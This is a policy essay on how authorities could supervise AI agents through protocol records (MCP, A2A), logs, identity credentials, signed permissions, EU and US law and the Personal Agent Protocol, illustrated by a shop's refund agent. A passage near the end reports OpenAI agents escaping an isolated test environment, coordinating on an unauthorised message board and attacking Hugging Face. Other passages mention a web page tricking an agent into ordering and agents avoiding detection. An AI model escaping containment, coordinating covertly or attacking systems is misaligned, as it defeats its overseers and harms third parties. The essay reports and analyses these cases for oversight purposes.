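| Regulator | Published documents, and the chat if an inspector poses as a customer | All the rest, until somebody hands it over |

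A regulator investigating the shop will usually want a source other than the shop. The tool provider is one candidate, because it has its own record of the refund and the shop cannot edit that record.

Gateways are closer to O'Reilly's traffic police, because they stand between the parties and can stop a call before it arrives. The July headers let them route calls and apply policy without reading the body, which the Agentic AI Foundation presents as one of the revision's main practical benefits. Nwodo and Garg point out that when a gateway blocks a call, the tool provider never receives it, so there may be no evidence of the attempt outside the agent's software unless the gateway writes its own record. A company is also free to run no gateway and let its agents call tools directly.

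Companies that run agents or supply their tools can learn a great deal from aggregate usage data. In Model Context Protocol's July announcement (2026), Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reported that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month. Anthropic gives companies that publish connectors in its directory a dashboard of their adoption, errors and delays, broken down by Claude product. A payment company listed there could therefore see how often its refund tool fails in Claude's apps. Anthropic presumably has the same figures for every connector in the directory, but authorities have no comparable data for any tool.

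### Actions that never cross an open protocol

The shop may well send only one of the refund agent's two tool calls over MCP, because its software can query its own order database directly. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), a draft that engineers at Five9 and Cisco wrote for the internet's main standards body, separates exchanges within one organisation from exchanges between organisations. A travel site's agent, for instance, might use the site's own booking service as well as the airlines'. A shared protocol is most valuable between companies, because within one company the same programmers can change both ends whenever they like.

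The same goes for agents that talk to each other. Rosenberg and Jennings describe a bank customer who asks a chat agent to close all their accounts. The chat agent passes the job to a second agent, which closes the accounts, updates the databases and sends the emails without talking to the customer. They also describe a "sidebar", in which one agent consults another out of the user's sight. The shop's refund agent could consult a fraud-checking agent from the same supplier in this way, learn that the customer has claimed three times since January, and refuse the claim. That exchange might explain the whole decision, and it could take place without MCP or A2A.

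Other actions do reach outside the company, but through interfaces older than MCP. A computer-use agent that pays the refund through the payment company's website leaves a login and a submitted form in the site's logs, much as an employee would. An agent with command-line access could write a short script that calls the payment company's ordinary business interface. Both methods leave records, but not in MCP's format, and the records may not show that an agent was involved.

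Sometimes an agent's browsing does pass through MCP, but the messages reveal little about what the agent did. One of Alexander's examples is a server for Playwright, a tool that lets software control a web browser. Messages to such a server would record that the agent opened a page, typed a number into a box and clicked a button. The tool name in the header would be some variant of "click" whether the button issued a refund or closed an account. The most popular server in Rosenblat and colleagues' data, Browser Use, was of this general type, so the problem isn't rare.

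The first premise is therefore strongest when one company calls another company's tool and that tool has a narrow, descriptive purpose. It is weak for anything that happens inside one firm's product, and an operator who wants to avoid attention can bypass the protocol in several ways.

### What outsiders have learned from public servers

Outsiders can study the tools that developers publish, even though they can't read private calls. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers about 177,000 MCP tools from November 2024 to February 2026. Its sources include MCP's official GitHub repository, which contributed 841 servers to the final data, and a popular GitHub list called "awesome MCP servers", which contributed 781. The study classified tools by their direct impact. Perception tools, which let an agent take in information, made up 50.6% of the tools but only 31.7% of the downloads, so more than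 two-thirds of downloads were of other kinds of tools.

From the published description of a refund tool, a regulator can tell what an agent would be able to do with it before anyone complains. The study compares its data with research on single products, including OpenAI's on ChatGPT, Anthropic's on Claude and Perplexity's on its Comet browser. Those companies can analyse actual use, but only of their own products. The public tools in the study come from nearly all providers, and nobody had to ask a company for access to them.

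However, the study has to use downloads as a stand-in for use, and downloads are a particularly bad measure for the refund agent. The payment company runs its refund tool on its own machines. Shops connect to it and download nothing, so the tool could process a million refunds without adding to the count. Even a determined search would miss some servers. Anthropic is testing tunnels that connect Claude to MCP servers inside a company's private network, which have no public address.

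Published code can also show how tools behave. Before abolishing sessions, Alexander had a language model check a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers to find out who would be affected. In 90% of them, the application did not refer to session numbers, and only 2.5% stored application data under one. An authority could use the same inexpensive method to estimate, for example, how many published payment tools prompt for confirmation before sending money. The estimate would cover only the code as published, which an operator may have changed before installing it.

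The authority's engineers could also connect to live servers themselves. Since July, every MCP server has had to answer a discovery request with the protocol versions and capabilities it supports. A server is also no longer allowed to vary its list of tools from one connection to the next, as it could when the protocol let it reveal extra tools halfway through a session. The list can still depend on the caller's permissions, so an inspector with a free account might see fewer tools than a paying shop.

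A few companies publish data from their own systems. Hugging Face runs more than 2,500 MCP servers and releases detailed data on the clients that connect to them. Its engineers have also reported that, under the old rules, a single tool call could involve more than 100 protocol messages, so counting messages could overstate the number of agents' actions by a factor of more than 100. The client data cover only one company's servers, and the clients' names are self-reported, but unlike download counts, the data record actual connections.

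## What regulators need to see

How useful protocol messages are to an authority depends on what it is trying to find out. A consumer authority handling one complaint needs the full details of one refund. A central bank that fears a run on deposits needs very little information about each transfer, but it needs it for thousands of transfers within the hour.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

The usual starting point is the framework that Chan and colleagues presented in June 2024, five months before Anthropic released MCP. They sought visibility into agents already in use, because tests before release can't show what operators will do afterwards. Two shops may build very different agents from the same model if one adds a refund tool and the other instructs its agent to discourage claims.

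They propose three measures, each of which can be more or less intrusive. An agent identifier shows the other side that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It may be a bare label, or it may point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, its test results and past incidents, the tools it can use, the goal its user has set and the companies responsible. An authority that received complaints about a scam could look up the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. (A2A's agent cards, despite the shared name, are much more modest documents.)

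Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, almost certainly with software, and flagging or stopping the bad ones. It doesn't require storing the data, and Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging service that deletes abusive messages without keeping the chat. It works best for enforcing clear rules. Software can stop a £3,800 refund on a £38 kettle, but it can't detect from one refusal that the agent has been turning down valid claims all month.

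With activity logs, an investigator can find that kind of pattern later. A log may contain anything from a daily summary to every input and output. If harm builds up slowly, the log may have to outlast the agent. If a new agent takes over an old one's task and memory, an investigator may need the logs of both. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff over several years. Any bias in its choices could be hard to spot, and the worst effects might appear only when someone looks at how companies in general use such agents.

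More informative records are usually more intrusive, and Chan and colleagues don't try to settle how much information is right. But they distinguish how detailed a record is from how many records someone may see. The shop could give an authority its monthly count of refused refunds, a file of every refusal with the names removed, or one named customer's conversation. The authority could have access to all such records, search them within approved limits, or have to request particular ones and explain why. Chan and colleagues would allow the authority the minimum its purpose requires.

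All three measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent as a service, because the company can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. No such company is involved when someone downloads an open model and runs an agent at home. For these cases, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on cloud companies, which can notice very large deployments and ask what they are for, and on tool providers, which can refuse agents that lack an identifier.

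Both approaches have gaps. A fraudster with one laptop doesn't need a cloud company, and an agent that clicks through a bank's website like a person may never present an identifier. Both would also burden everyone else. A few cloud companies serve much of the economy, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring society as a whole, and if useful tools accepted only agents from approved suppliers, people would have to use those suppliers. Chan and colleagues suggest milder versions, such as voluntary standards, free certificates for identifiers, and requirements for high-risk tools only. Even so, visibility is "much more difficult" to obtain when deployment is decentralised, according to the summary of the paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website.

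Engineers have put a lot of work into identifiers since 2024. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) lists several efforts, including a Microsoft product that gives agents identities within one company's systems and an agent standards initiative that the US standards institute NIST began in February 2026. A related NIST concept paper describes the starting point as poor because companies commonly treat agents as generic service accounts with no identity of their own. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, has run a system of signed credentials for agents since March. The other two measures have also advanced, through gateways that can block a tool call and trace numbers that became standard in MCP in July. But these systems mainly help companies deal with each other and run their own agents, and an authority gets nothing from them automatically.

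### Five tasks and the information they require

The table below lists what an authority would need for each of five common tasks. The word in brackets shows whether recorded MCP and A2A messages, including the published tool descriptions and agent cards, could meet that need if the authority had them.

| Task | Information | Detail | Speed | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing: may this agent go into use? | Purpose, tools, test results, responsible company (partly) | Documents about the system, no personal data (partly) | Before launch (partly) | One product (yes) |
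| Market surveillance: do agents in use follow the rules? | Who runs which agents, for what, and with what results (partly) | Totals, plus samples to check them (partly) | Every month or quarter (yes) | Every agent in a sector (no) |
| Incident investigation: what went wrong? | Each step, with the instructions and approvals behind it (partly) | Everything, including identities (partly) | Secure the records within hours, read them within days (yes) | One event, often across several companies (partly) |
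| Consumer redress: did the company treat this person lawfully? | The request, the decision and the reason (no) | One customer's whole file (no) | Within weeks, from records that may be a year or more old (partly) | One case, then others like it (no) |
| Tracking shared risks: are many agents doing the same thing? | Volume, timing, and the models and data sources that agents share (partly) | Totals without names (yes) | Minutes in a financial market, months for slow effects (yes) | The whole population (no) |

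Few authorities license agents themselves, but a firm that needs a licence to manage people's savings may want an agent to do some of the work. The regulator has to decide on the licence before the agent has sent any messages. A list of the agent's tools would at least show whether it can sell a customer's investments without asking, but finding out whether it would do so sensibly requires testing.

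Market surveillance, the EU's term for checks on products already on sale, depends on knowing how many cases the agents have handled. Three hundred complaints about refund agents would be alarming if the agents had handled a thousand claims, and much less so if they had handled ten million. The payment company can count the refunds that passed through its own tool, but not the claims that agents refused or the refunds that went through a competitor.

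Totals matter even more when agents make very small transactions, because no authority will investigate them individually. Kroehl cites a marketplace that reports 165 million transactions by 69,000 bots, worth $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each.

An investigator needs much more detail about far fewer events. The investigator must immediately stop anyone from deleting the records, but can wait a few days to read them. If the shop's agent paid a thousand refunds to the same fraudster, records of the MCP calls would show the times, amounts and order numbers, and a shared trace number could link them to the payment company's records. The shop's own files would contain the instructions that led the agent to pay the refunds and any approval by an employee.

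Protocol data is least useful for consumer redress, because the best evidence of why a shop's agent refused a customer's claim is the chat, the shop's instructions to the agent and whatever the model wrote before it decided. If the customer was right, the authority will also want to find everyone else who was treated the same way, which means searching the shop's records for similar conversations.

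### What companies must already record and report

EU law comes closest to requiring the records an investigator would want. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial changes, to help the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) monitor it after sale, and to help the deployer monitor it in operation.

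Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both cover only the logs under the company's control. Six months would be enough for a wrongful refusal in March that came to light in June. But EU consumers have at least two years to complain about faulty goods, so a dispute could easily outlast the log. Each company also keeps only its own part of the record, and neither article requires anyone to combine the parts.

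None of these three articles applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. The refund agent will probably never come under these articles, because handling refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

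The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter, and its starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must notify the authority within 15 days of learning of an incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part of the Act, so it isn't clear that any system falls under Article 73 before December 2027.

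Some of the article's provisions would help an investigator. The provider may send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under draft European Commission guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

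But an incident counts as serious only if it involves death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Several hundred wrongly refused kettle refunds would be hard to fit under any of these. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

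Two American states also regulate at the model level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. Both laws focus on catastrophes, such as people being injured after a developer loses control of a model. They apply to the companies whose models run most agents, but an authority wouldn't learn from these reports how many agents those models run or what the agents routinely do.

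Singapore's framework, by contrast, deals specifically with agents. The country's digital ministry announced it at Davos in January 2026 as guidance for organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Its advice on buying agents from outside suppliers resembles Chan and colleagues' list. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, buyers should check that each agent can have its own identity token and that the product keeps detailed logs of tool use and access, and should consider alternatives if not. Version 1.5 followed in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It added guidance on managing agents' identities and on monitoring agents that use outside tools, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

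Kroehl writes that the framework "requires" each agent to carry a verifiable identity and an audit trail. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* confirms that the framework is non-binding, so these are not legal requirements. An organisation that follows it closely will have much better records than most, but has no duty under the framework to show them to an authority.

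### Senator Warner's bill

A bill in the US Senate would connect official oversight to open protocols more directly. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, which appears in the official record as U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), or the AI AGENT Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported shortly afterwards that it was pending before the Senate commerce committee. (In October, Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that an objection had blocked a Warner bill on AI safety, but that was apparently a different one.)

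The bill is mainly about competition. It would give people the right to have an agent of their choice act for them on large online platforms, which would have to give these agents access on fair terms. In return, companies that offer the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, and the agents would have to act in their users' interests. The FTC could remove a company from the register.

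The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for its user and hand them over when the user asks, except for any the user has told it to delete. NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols for several purposes, including "the creation of auditable records", or to develop standards itself where none exist. Davis Wright Tremaine describes similar duties in the version Warner introduced.

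Under the draft, the FTC would therefore know which companies offer such agents. It would also receive a report each time a platform turned an agent away under its security or privacy standards, and the public could read an edited version. This would be a real improvement for market surveillance over having no register. The detailed records would go first to the user, who is the right person to have them in a dispute over a hotel booking. But no single user could work out how an agent treats everyone.

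The bill also leaves out some agents. The shop's refund agent falls outside the definition because it works for the shop. A customer's own agent that filed the claim might fall within it if the shop sold through a large platform, which the draft defines as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that take over a user's browser and act on a platform as if they were the user. The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

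Two of Warner's other proposals concern information about harm. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modeled on the one in aviation. Warner also planned to reintroduce a bill on AI-generated content that could disrupt financial markets. That bill might help with a faked photograph of a burning refinery, but it seems less suited to a case in which the news is true and thousands of agents react to it in the same way.

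### Harm spread over many agents

Suppose 40,000 people let agents manage their savings, and each holds £5,000 in the same bond fund through one of thirty brokers. An official inflation figure comes out worse than expected, and within five minutes every agent sells. The log of any one agent would show a cautious, lawful decision, quite possibly the one its owner would have made. The average broker would see about 1,300 customers sell £6.7 million of the fund, which might look like ordinary busy trading. But the fund has to raise £200 million, and if it sells bonds quickly, their prices fall and other agents may react.

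Article 73 would be little use here even if it covered these agents, because the provider's report depends on a likely causal link between its system and the harm, and no single agent caused the fall. An authority would need the time and size of each sale and some idea of what the sellers had in common, such as the same model or news feed. It wouldn't need names, at least at first, which makes this one of the less intrusive forms of supervision, though it has to cover more companies than any other.

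MCP calls to the brokers' tools could supply the times and amounts, but the protocol has no standard field for the model behind a call, and each broker would have to hand over its own records. The fund's manager would see the total immediately but might not know that agents were responsible. The models' developers might be better placed, because three of them supply nearly all the widely used agents. A developer could notice thousands of conversations about selling the same fund if it looked for them and its contracts with customers allowed that.

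Chan and colleagues cite the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as an example of a feedback loop between automated trading programs. Share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account, partly because they had to piece together records from many sources. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission required the exchanges to build a single audit trail of orders across the stock and options markets, with synchronised clocks, and most brokers began reporting to it in 2020. These regulators had decades of experience and broad legal powers, and their data was far more uniform than AI agents' tool calls.

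Chan and colleagues suggest monitoring that combines data from many agents and raises an alert when some measure of their joint activity passes a threshold. Prices that move together, for instance, can be a sign of collusion, but two shops' agents might also both raise the price of kettles because steel has become more expensive. To tell the difference, an authority would have to examine costs and find out whether the agents had been in contact. It can therefore use the combined data to decide where to look, but it will still need some detailed logs.

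A regulator may also need to know when one person controls several accounts. Chan and colleagues note that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying details from traders above a certain size so that it can add up their activity across brokers. Without something similar for agents, a regulator couldn't tell 40,000 separate savers from one speculator with 40,000 accounts.

In a case from July 2026, agents coordinated deliberately. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of a follow-up investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages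 and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them carried out the attack.

A regulator that monitored only A2A traffic would have missed messages on an improvised board, and any one agent's log would have contained only a fraction of the plan. All the agents belonged to one company, which could compare their logs. If 700 operators had each run one agent, someone would first have had to realise that the logs were related.

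## Knowing who is behind an agent

The second premise is that someone can tie an agent's dealings to a responsible party. This is fairly easy for the shop's refund agent, because the payment company has a contract with the shop and each refund call normally carries a credential for the shop's account. It is harder when the agent works for the customer. The customer might take the £38 refund and tell their own agent to buy another kettle by Friday for no more than £40. The shop that receives this order has no contract with the company running the agent and may never have dealt with the customer.

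### Four questions about identity

People use "agent identity" for the answers to four questions, each of which needs its own evidence. The product in the table is invented.

| Question | Answer for the kettle order | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | BuyMate 3, running on a particular model | Usually just the operator's word |
| Who operates it? | The company that runs BuyMate | A request signed with that company's key |
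| For whom does it act? | The customer | A sign-in at the shop, or a statement from someone who has checked who the customer is |
| What did that person permit? | One kettle, at most £40, by Friday | A permission that the customer has signed |

An authority investigating fraud needs to identify the operator or person behind the agent, and may not need to know which model wrote the order. If thousands of agents make the same mistake, it needs the software's name and version but probably not the name of any person or operator.

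Engineers tend to work on these questions separately. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors include engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes that a platform hosting agents should vouch for each one under an identifier it never reuses. An outside service would decide once to trust the platform and could then recognise its agents without registering them individually. The draft covers agents that act on their own behalf and leaves acting for a user to other mechanisms. It has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body where it was posted.

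The first question is the hardest to answer from outside. An operator can sign a statement that BuyMate runs on a certain model, but the signature proves only that the operator made the statement. The operator could later switch to a cheaper model and keep signing the same statement.

### How a signed request identifies the operator

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, applies this to web requests:

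1. The operator publishes its public key at an address on its own domain, say buymate.example.
2. When the agent contacts the shop, the operator's software chooses which parts of the request to protect, adds the time and an expiry, and signs the result with the private key.
3. The request travels with the signature and a pointer to the public key.
4. The shop's server fetches the key and checks the signature against the request it received. If anyone has changed a protected part on the way, the check fails.
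5. The server also checks the expiry, and ideally rejects a signature it has already seen, so that nobody can copy a valid request and send it again.

If all this succeeds, the shop knows that someone with buymate.example's private key signed the request. This is far better evidence than MCP's unverified `clientInfo` field.

But the signature identifies a domain, which anyone can register for a few pounds, and an authority still has to find the business behind it. The signature also protects only what the operator chose to include. If it covers the shop's address and the time but not the body of the request, a relay that can decrypt the traffic could change an order for one kettle to ten without invalidating the signature. And if a malicious web page tricks the agent into placing an order, the operator's software will sign that order like any other.

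### How a person's permission becomes evidence

Most systems for delegating access build on OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect a calendar to an app without giving the app their password. The Personal Agent Protocol, which the software company Sierra and Meta are developing, adapts it to agents that shop, book and complain for one person. (Its nickname is Poppy.)

Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes how a customer gives an agent access to a shop. The shop publishes a file at a fixed address on its website, listing how to sign in and how an agent may reach the shop. The customer's agent reads the file and sends the customer to the shop's own sign-in page, where the customer chooses what the agent may do. The agent then receives a short-lived signed token, a piece of text that it attaches to its requests. The agent keeps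 its access until the customer or the shop revokes it.

The shop now knows whose account the agent is using, but it knows less about what the customer wanted. According to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, the first draft offered a choice between read-only and write access and left finer limits for later. Version 1.0 is more detailed. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces an example with separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and using saved addresses. The company can also flag irreversible changes. None of the permissions in the example sets a price limit.

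People may also grant broader permissions than they intend. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) explains that agents using MCP servers request permission for everything they might conceivably do. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, now lets developers choose which of these permissions users can refuse while still connecting. If a log entry shows that the customer allowed BuyMate to "change orders", they may therefore have accepted that permission only because they wanted to buy a kettle.

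Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the IETF group responsible for OAuth held a series of meetings in September on whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The proposals discussed there are at different stages, and discussion in the group doesn't make any of them a standard.

With ordinary OAuth, the shop also holds the record of what the customer agreed to, which is awkward if the two are in dispute. Payment protocols try to fix this by having the customer sign a statement. The first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, calls these signed statements mandates. A customer who is present approves the exact basket with a key on their own device, while one who will be away signs an intent in advance, saying what the agent may buy, within what limits and until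 when. A further mandate shows the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

Kroehl gives an example of such a permission from MolTrust's system. It lets an agent place orders with one shop, but bars the agent from the shop's administration pages and from passing the job to another agent. It also caps the value of each transaction and limits the agent to 20 transactions an hour, between 8:00 and 20:00 Zurich time. The permission expires after three months and includes an address where the shop can check whether it has been cancelled. Software that follows the rules refuses anything the permission doesn't explicitly allow.

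The example omits two details that would matter to an investigator. It names a bank as the issuer and an agent as the holder, but not the customer, so an authority would have to ask the bank who the agent was acting for. It also sets no limit on total spending, so an agent could obey every line and still spend twenty times the maximum in an hour.

### A purchase with a £40 cap

Suppose the customer signs a permission on their phone for BuyMate to buy one kettle for at most £40 including delivery, valid until midnight on Friday. BuyMate finds one for £38 and sends a signed order with the permission attached. The shop checks both signatures, the cap, the expiry date and whether the customer has cancelled the permission. It then signs an offer stating the item and the price, BuyMate accepts, and the payment company takes the money.

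After the purchase, the shop has the order, the permission and its own offer, and BuyMate's operator should have copies. The payment company has a record of the amount and time. If nobody deletes or alters these records, they are much more useful for settling some complaints than others.

| Complaint | What the records establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "It spent £52" | The charge exceeded the cap | Whether the shop or the agent's operator bears the loss |
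| "It bought two" | The permission was for one kettle | Whether the shop had any means of noticing the second order, if the agent placed it elsewhere |
| "It's a stove-top kettle, and I wanted an electric one" | The purchase was within the permission | What the customer had asked the agent for |
| "I cancelled on Wednesday" | The times of the cancellation and the order | Whether the shop should have checked again before dispatch |
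| "I never agreed to this" | A key on the customer's phone signed the permission | Who was holding the phone, and what the screen displayed |

The dispute over the stove-top kettle is probably the most typical of these. The customer gave the instruction in ordinary English, and software turned it into a permission with fields. If the customer asked for an electric kettle and the software entered only "kettle", the mistake happened before anyone signed anything, and the evidence is in a chat that neither the shop nor the payment company received.

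One remedy is for the customer to approve the actual purchase as well. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software kits that implement Poppy's first draft and an extension for consequential actions. The company proposes a specific action, the person approves that exact version, and the company carries it out at most once. The customer could then have noticed the stove-top kettle. But people who must approve every purchase save less time by using an agent, and some will approve without reading. The extension therefore also allows standing permissions with limits on each term, which bring back the problem of wording.

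### The contest over access

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, alleging that Comet's agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user has the same right to access the site as the user. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent. Because a shop can block an agent it recognises, operators have a good reason to avoid recognition. An identity scheme therefore has to offer operators something in return for identifying their agents.

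Poppy is an attempt at such a bargain. According to its website, companies either block agents or let them act with all of a customer's powers, and both sides waste effort, companies on detecting agents and agents on hiding. Under the protocol, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show a reservation only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking. Agents that declare themselves get a faster route than clicking through web pages.

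Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol on 6 October 2026. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as their partners. Several of these companies have fairly clear interests in the protocol. Meta needs places where its personal agent, Muse, can shop, Sierra sells agents to the businesses that personal agents deal with, and Shopify and Walmart compete with Amazon. Dina's list does not include Amazon, Google, Anthropic or OpenAI.

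The group published a first draft on 9 October and version 1.0 in mid-November, by which time it had more than 100 design partners. Park's post shows their logos, including those of OpenAI and Visa. Muse now checks every site it visits for a Poppy file. Shopify automatically publishes one for its merchants, who are in more than 175 countries (葉, 2026, *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接*).

Actual use is harder to judge. On 17 November Park looked up the files of three Shopify shops and of Mercury, a financial technology company. All four followed version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for the new version couldn't have used them. Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances and request transfers, which go through the account's usual approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings. The announcement lists the lender Synchrony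 as an adopter but describes it only as exploring the idea.

Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, would help most in a dispute, but they are still only on the protocol's roadmap. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with some of the same problems, and Dina points out that Stripe and Shopify had already joined it. An authority may end up with several incompatible kinds of evidence for the same sort of purchase, which would undo some of the benefit of having only one format to learn.

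### Agents that don't declare themselves

This evidence depends on the agent presenting it, and often nothing forces the agent to do so. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, treats this as the central uncertainty. Some agents run in the cloud and sign their requests. Others work inside the customer's browser or phone, where the customer has already signed in, and the service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the person. Software that looks for unnatural clicking can sometimes pick up signs that a machine is probably at work, but it can't reliably establish that the customer authorised the agent.

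The shop still knows whose account placed the order, so an authority will usually have a person to start with. But the shop won't know that software was involved or who runs it. This may hardly matter for one complaint. If 10,000 people find orders on their accounts for kettles they never wanted, though, the most likely cause is a fault in one popular agent, and the shop's records would show nothing connecting those customers.

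Loosemore argues that services should stop depending on detection. When an agent provides evidence of who sent it and whether that person allowed this exact action, the service should check it. Before any consequential action, the service should also limit the action itself, whether a person or an agent is taking it. Loosemore suggests spending caps, asking the person to confirm again, a receipt and a way to undo the result. Services should treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human clicked.

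The shop, for example, might accept a £38 order from any signed-in session, ask for confirmation in the customer's banking app before accepting a £900 one, and hold deliveries to a new address for a few hours so the customer can cancel. Banks have used similar safeguards for years, and these protect people against thieves as well as faulty agents.

The approach has some practical weaknesses. The confirmation has to reach the person through a channel the agent doesn't control, because an agent that can read the customer's email can also answer the confirmation request. A cap low enough to contain a rogue agent will sometimes block a legitimate purchase, such as a washing machine. Loosemore's rule for agents that arrive openly is "No signature, no entry", but an agent that fails this test can often come back through the customer's browser, so stricter checks on declared agents increase the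 incentive to stay undeclared.

Shopping is also an easy case, because a purchase has a price and most goods can be returned. Loosemore admits not knowing whether the same methods will work for benefits, health or housing. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Even perfect identification would not have reduced the number of objections, since taxpayers are entitled to object. The published cases of this kind involve people and their representatives using AI, rather than agents acting alone.

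Limits on actions reduce the harm an unidentified agent can do, which may be what the public cares about most. But they don't help a regulator count such agents or find out which company to order to fix one, so they are more a substitute for the second premise than a defence of it.

### The case against compulsory identity

If voluntary identification leaves such gaps, a government could make it compulsory. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, comes close to making this case in *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026). Shikiar wants every agent to have a verifiable identity and every action to be traceable to a real person, who can withdraw permission at any time. Otherwise, in Shikiar's view, no merchant, bank or regulator can reliably tell a legitimate purchase from a malicious one. However, Shikiar is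 asking for open standards rather than a legal duty, and is writing about payments, where most buyers already give a name.

The same rule would be much more intrusive if it applied to everything agents do. Someone might have an agent look up a debt adviser, a clinic and a divorce lawyer in one evening. If the agent had to present the same identifier each time, the three could work out that they shared a client. In a draft posted at the IETF (2026), an individual developer objects that existing protocols identify agents as belonging to a platform rather than as acting for a person, and that none of them enforces a limit on what agents disclose. A shop could therefore learn more than it needs about a customer while an authority still couldn't tell whom the agent represents.

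Better design can reduce the problem. Poppy lets an agent ask about stock or a returns policy without anyone signing in. The kits that Charles describes give each company a different number for the same person, so the clinic and the lawyer couldn't match their records, though the agent's operator still could. This may suit an authority, which could send legal requests to one place, but it gives the operator an unusually complete picture of a person's life. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, warns that whoever sees sessions across many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can, and could use them to target advertising or charge some customers more. Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, is one of the two companies leading the protocol.

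The other objection concerns competition. Poppy lets each company decide which personal agents to admit, which is sensible for a bank. But if the large shops accept only a few well-known operators, a small developer's agent may have nowhere to shop, even if it identifies itself honestly. Neely advises businesses to ask whether an uncertified agent can still reach them, and who sets the default permissions, because most customers will accept the defaults.

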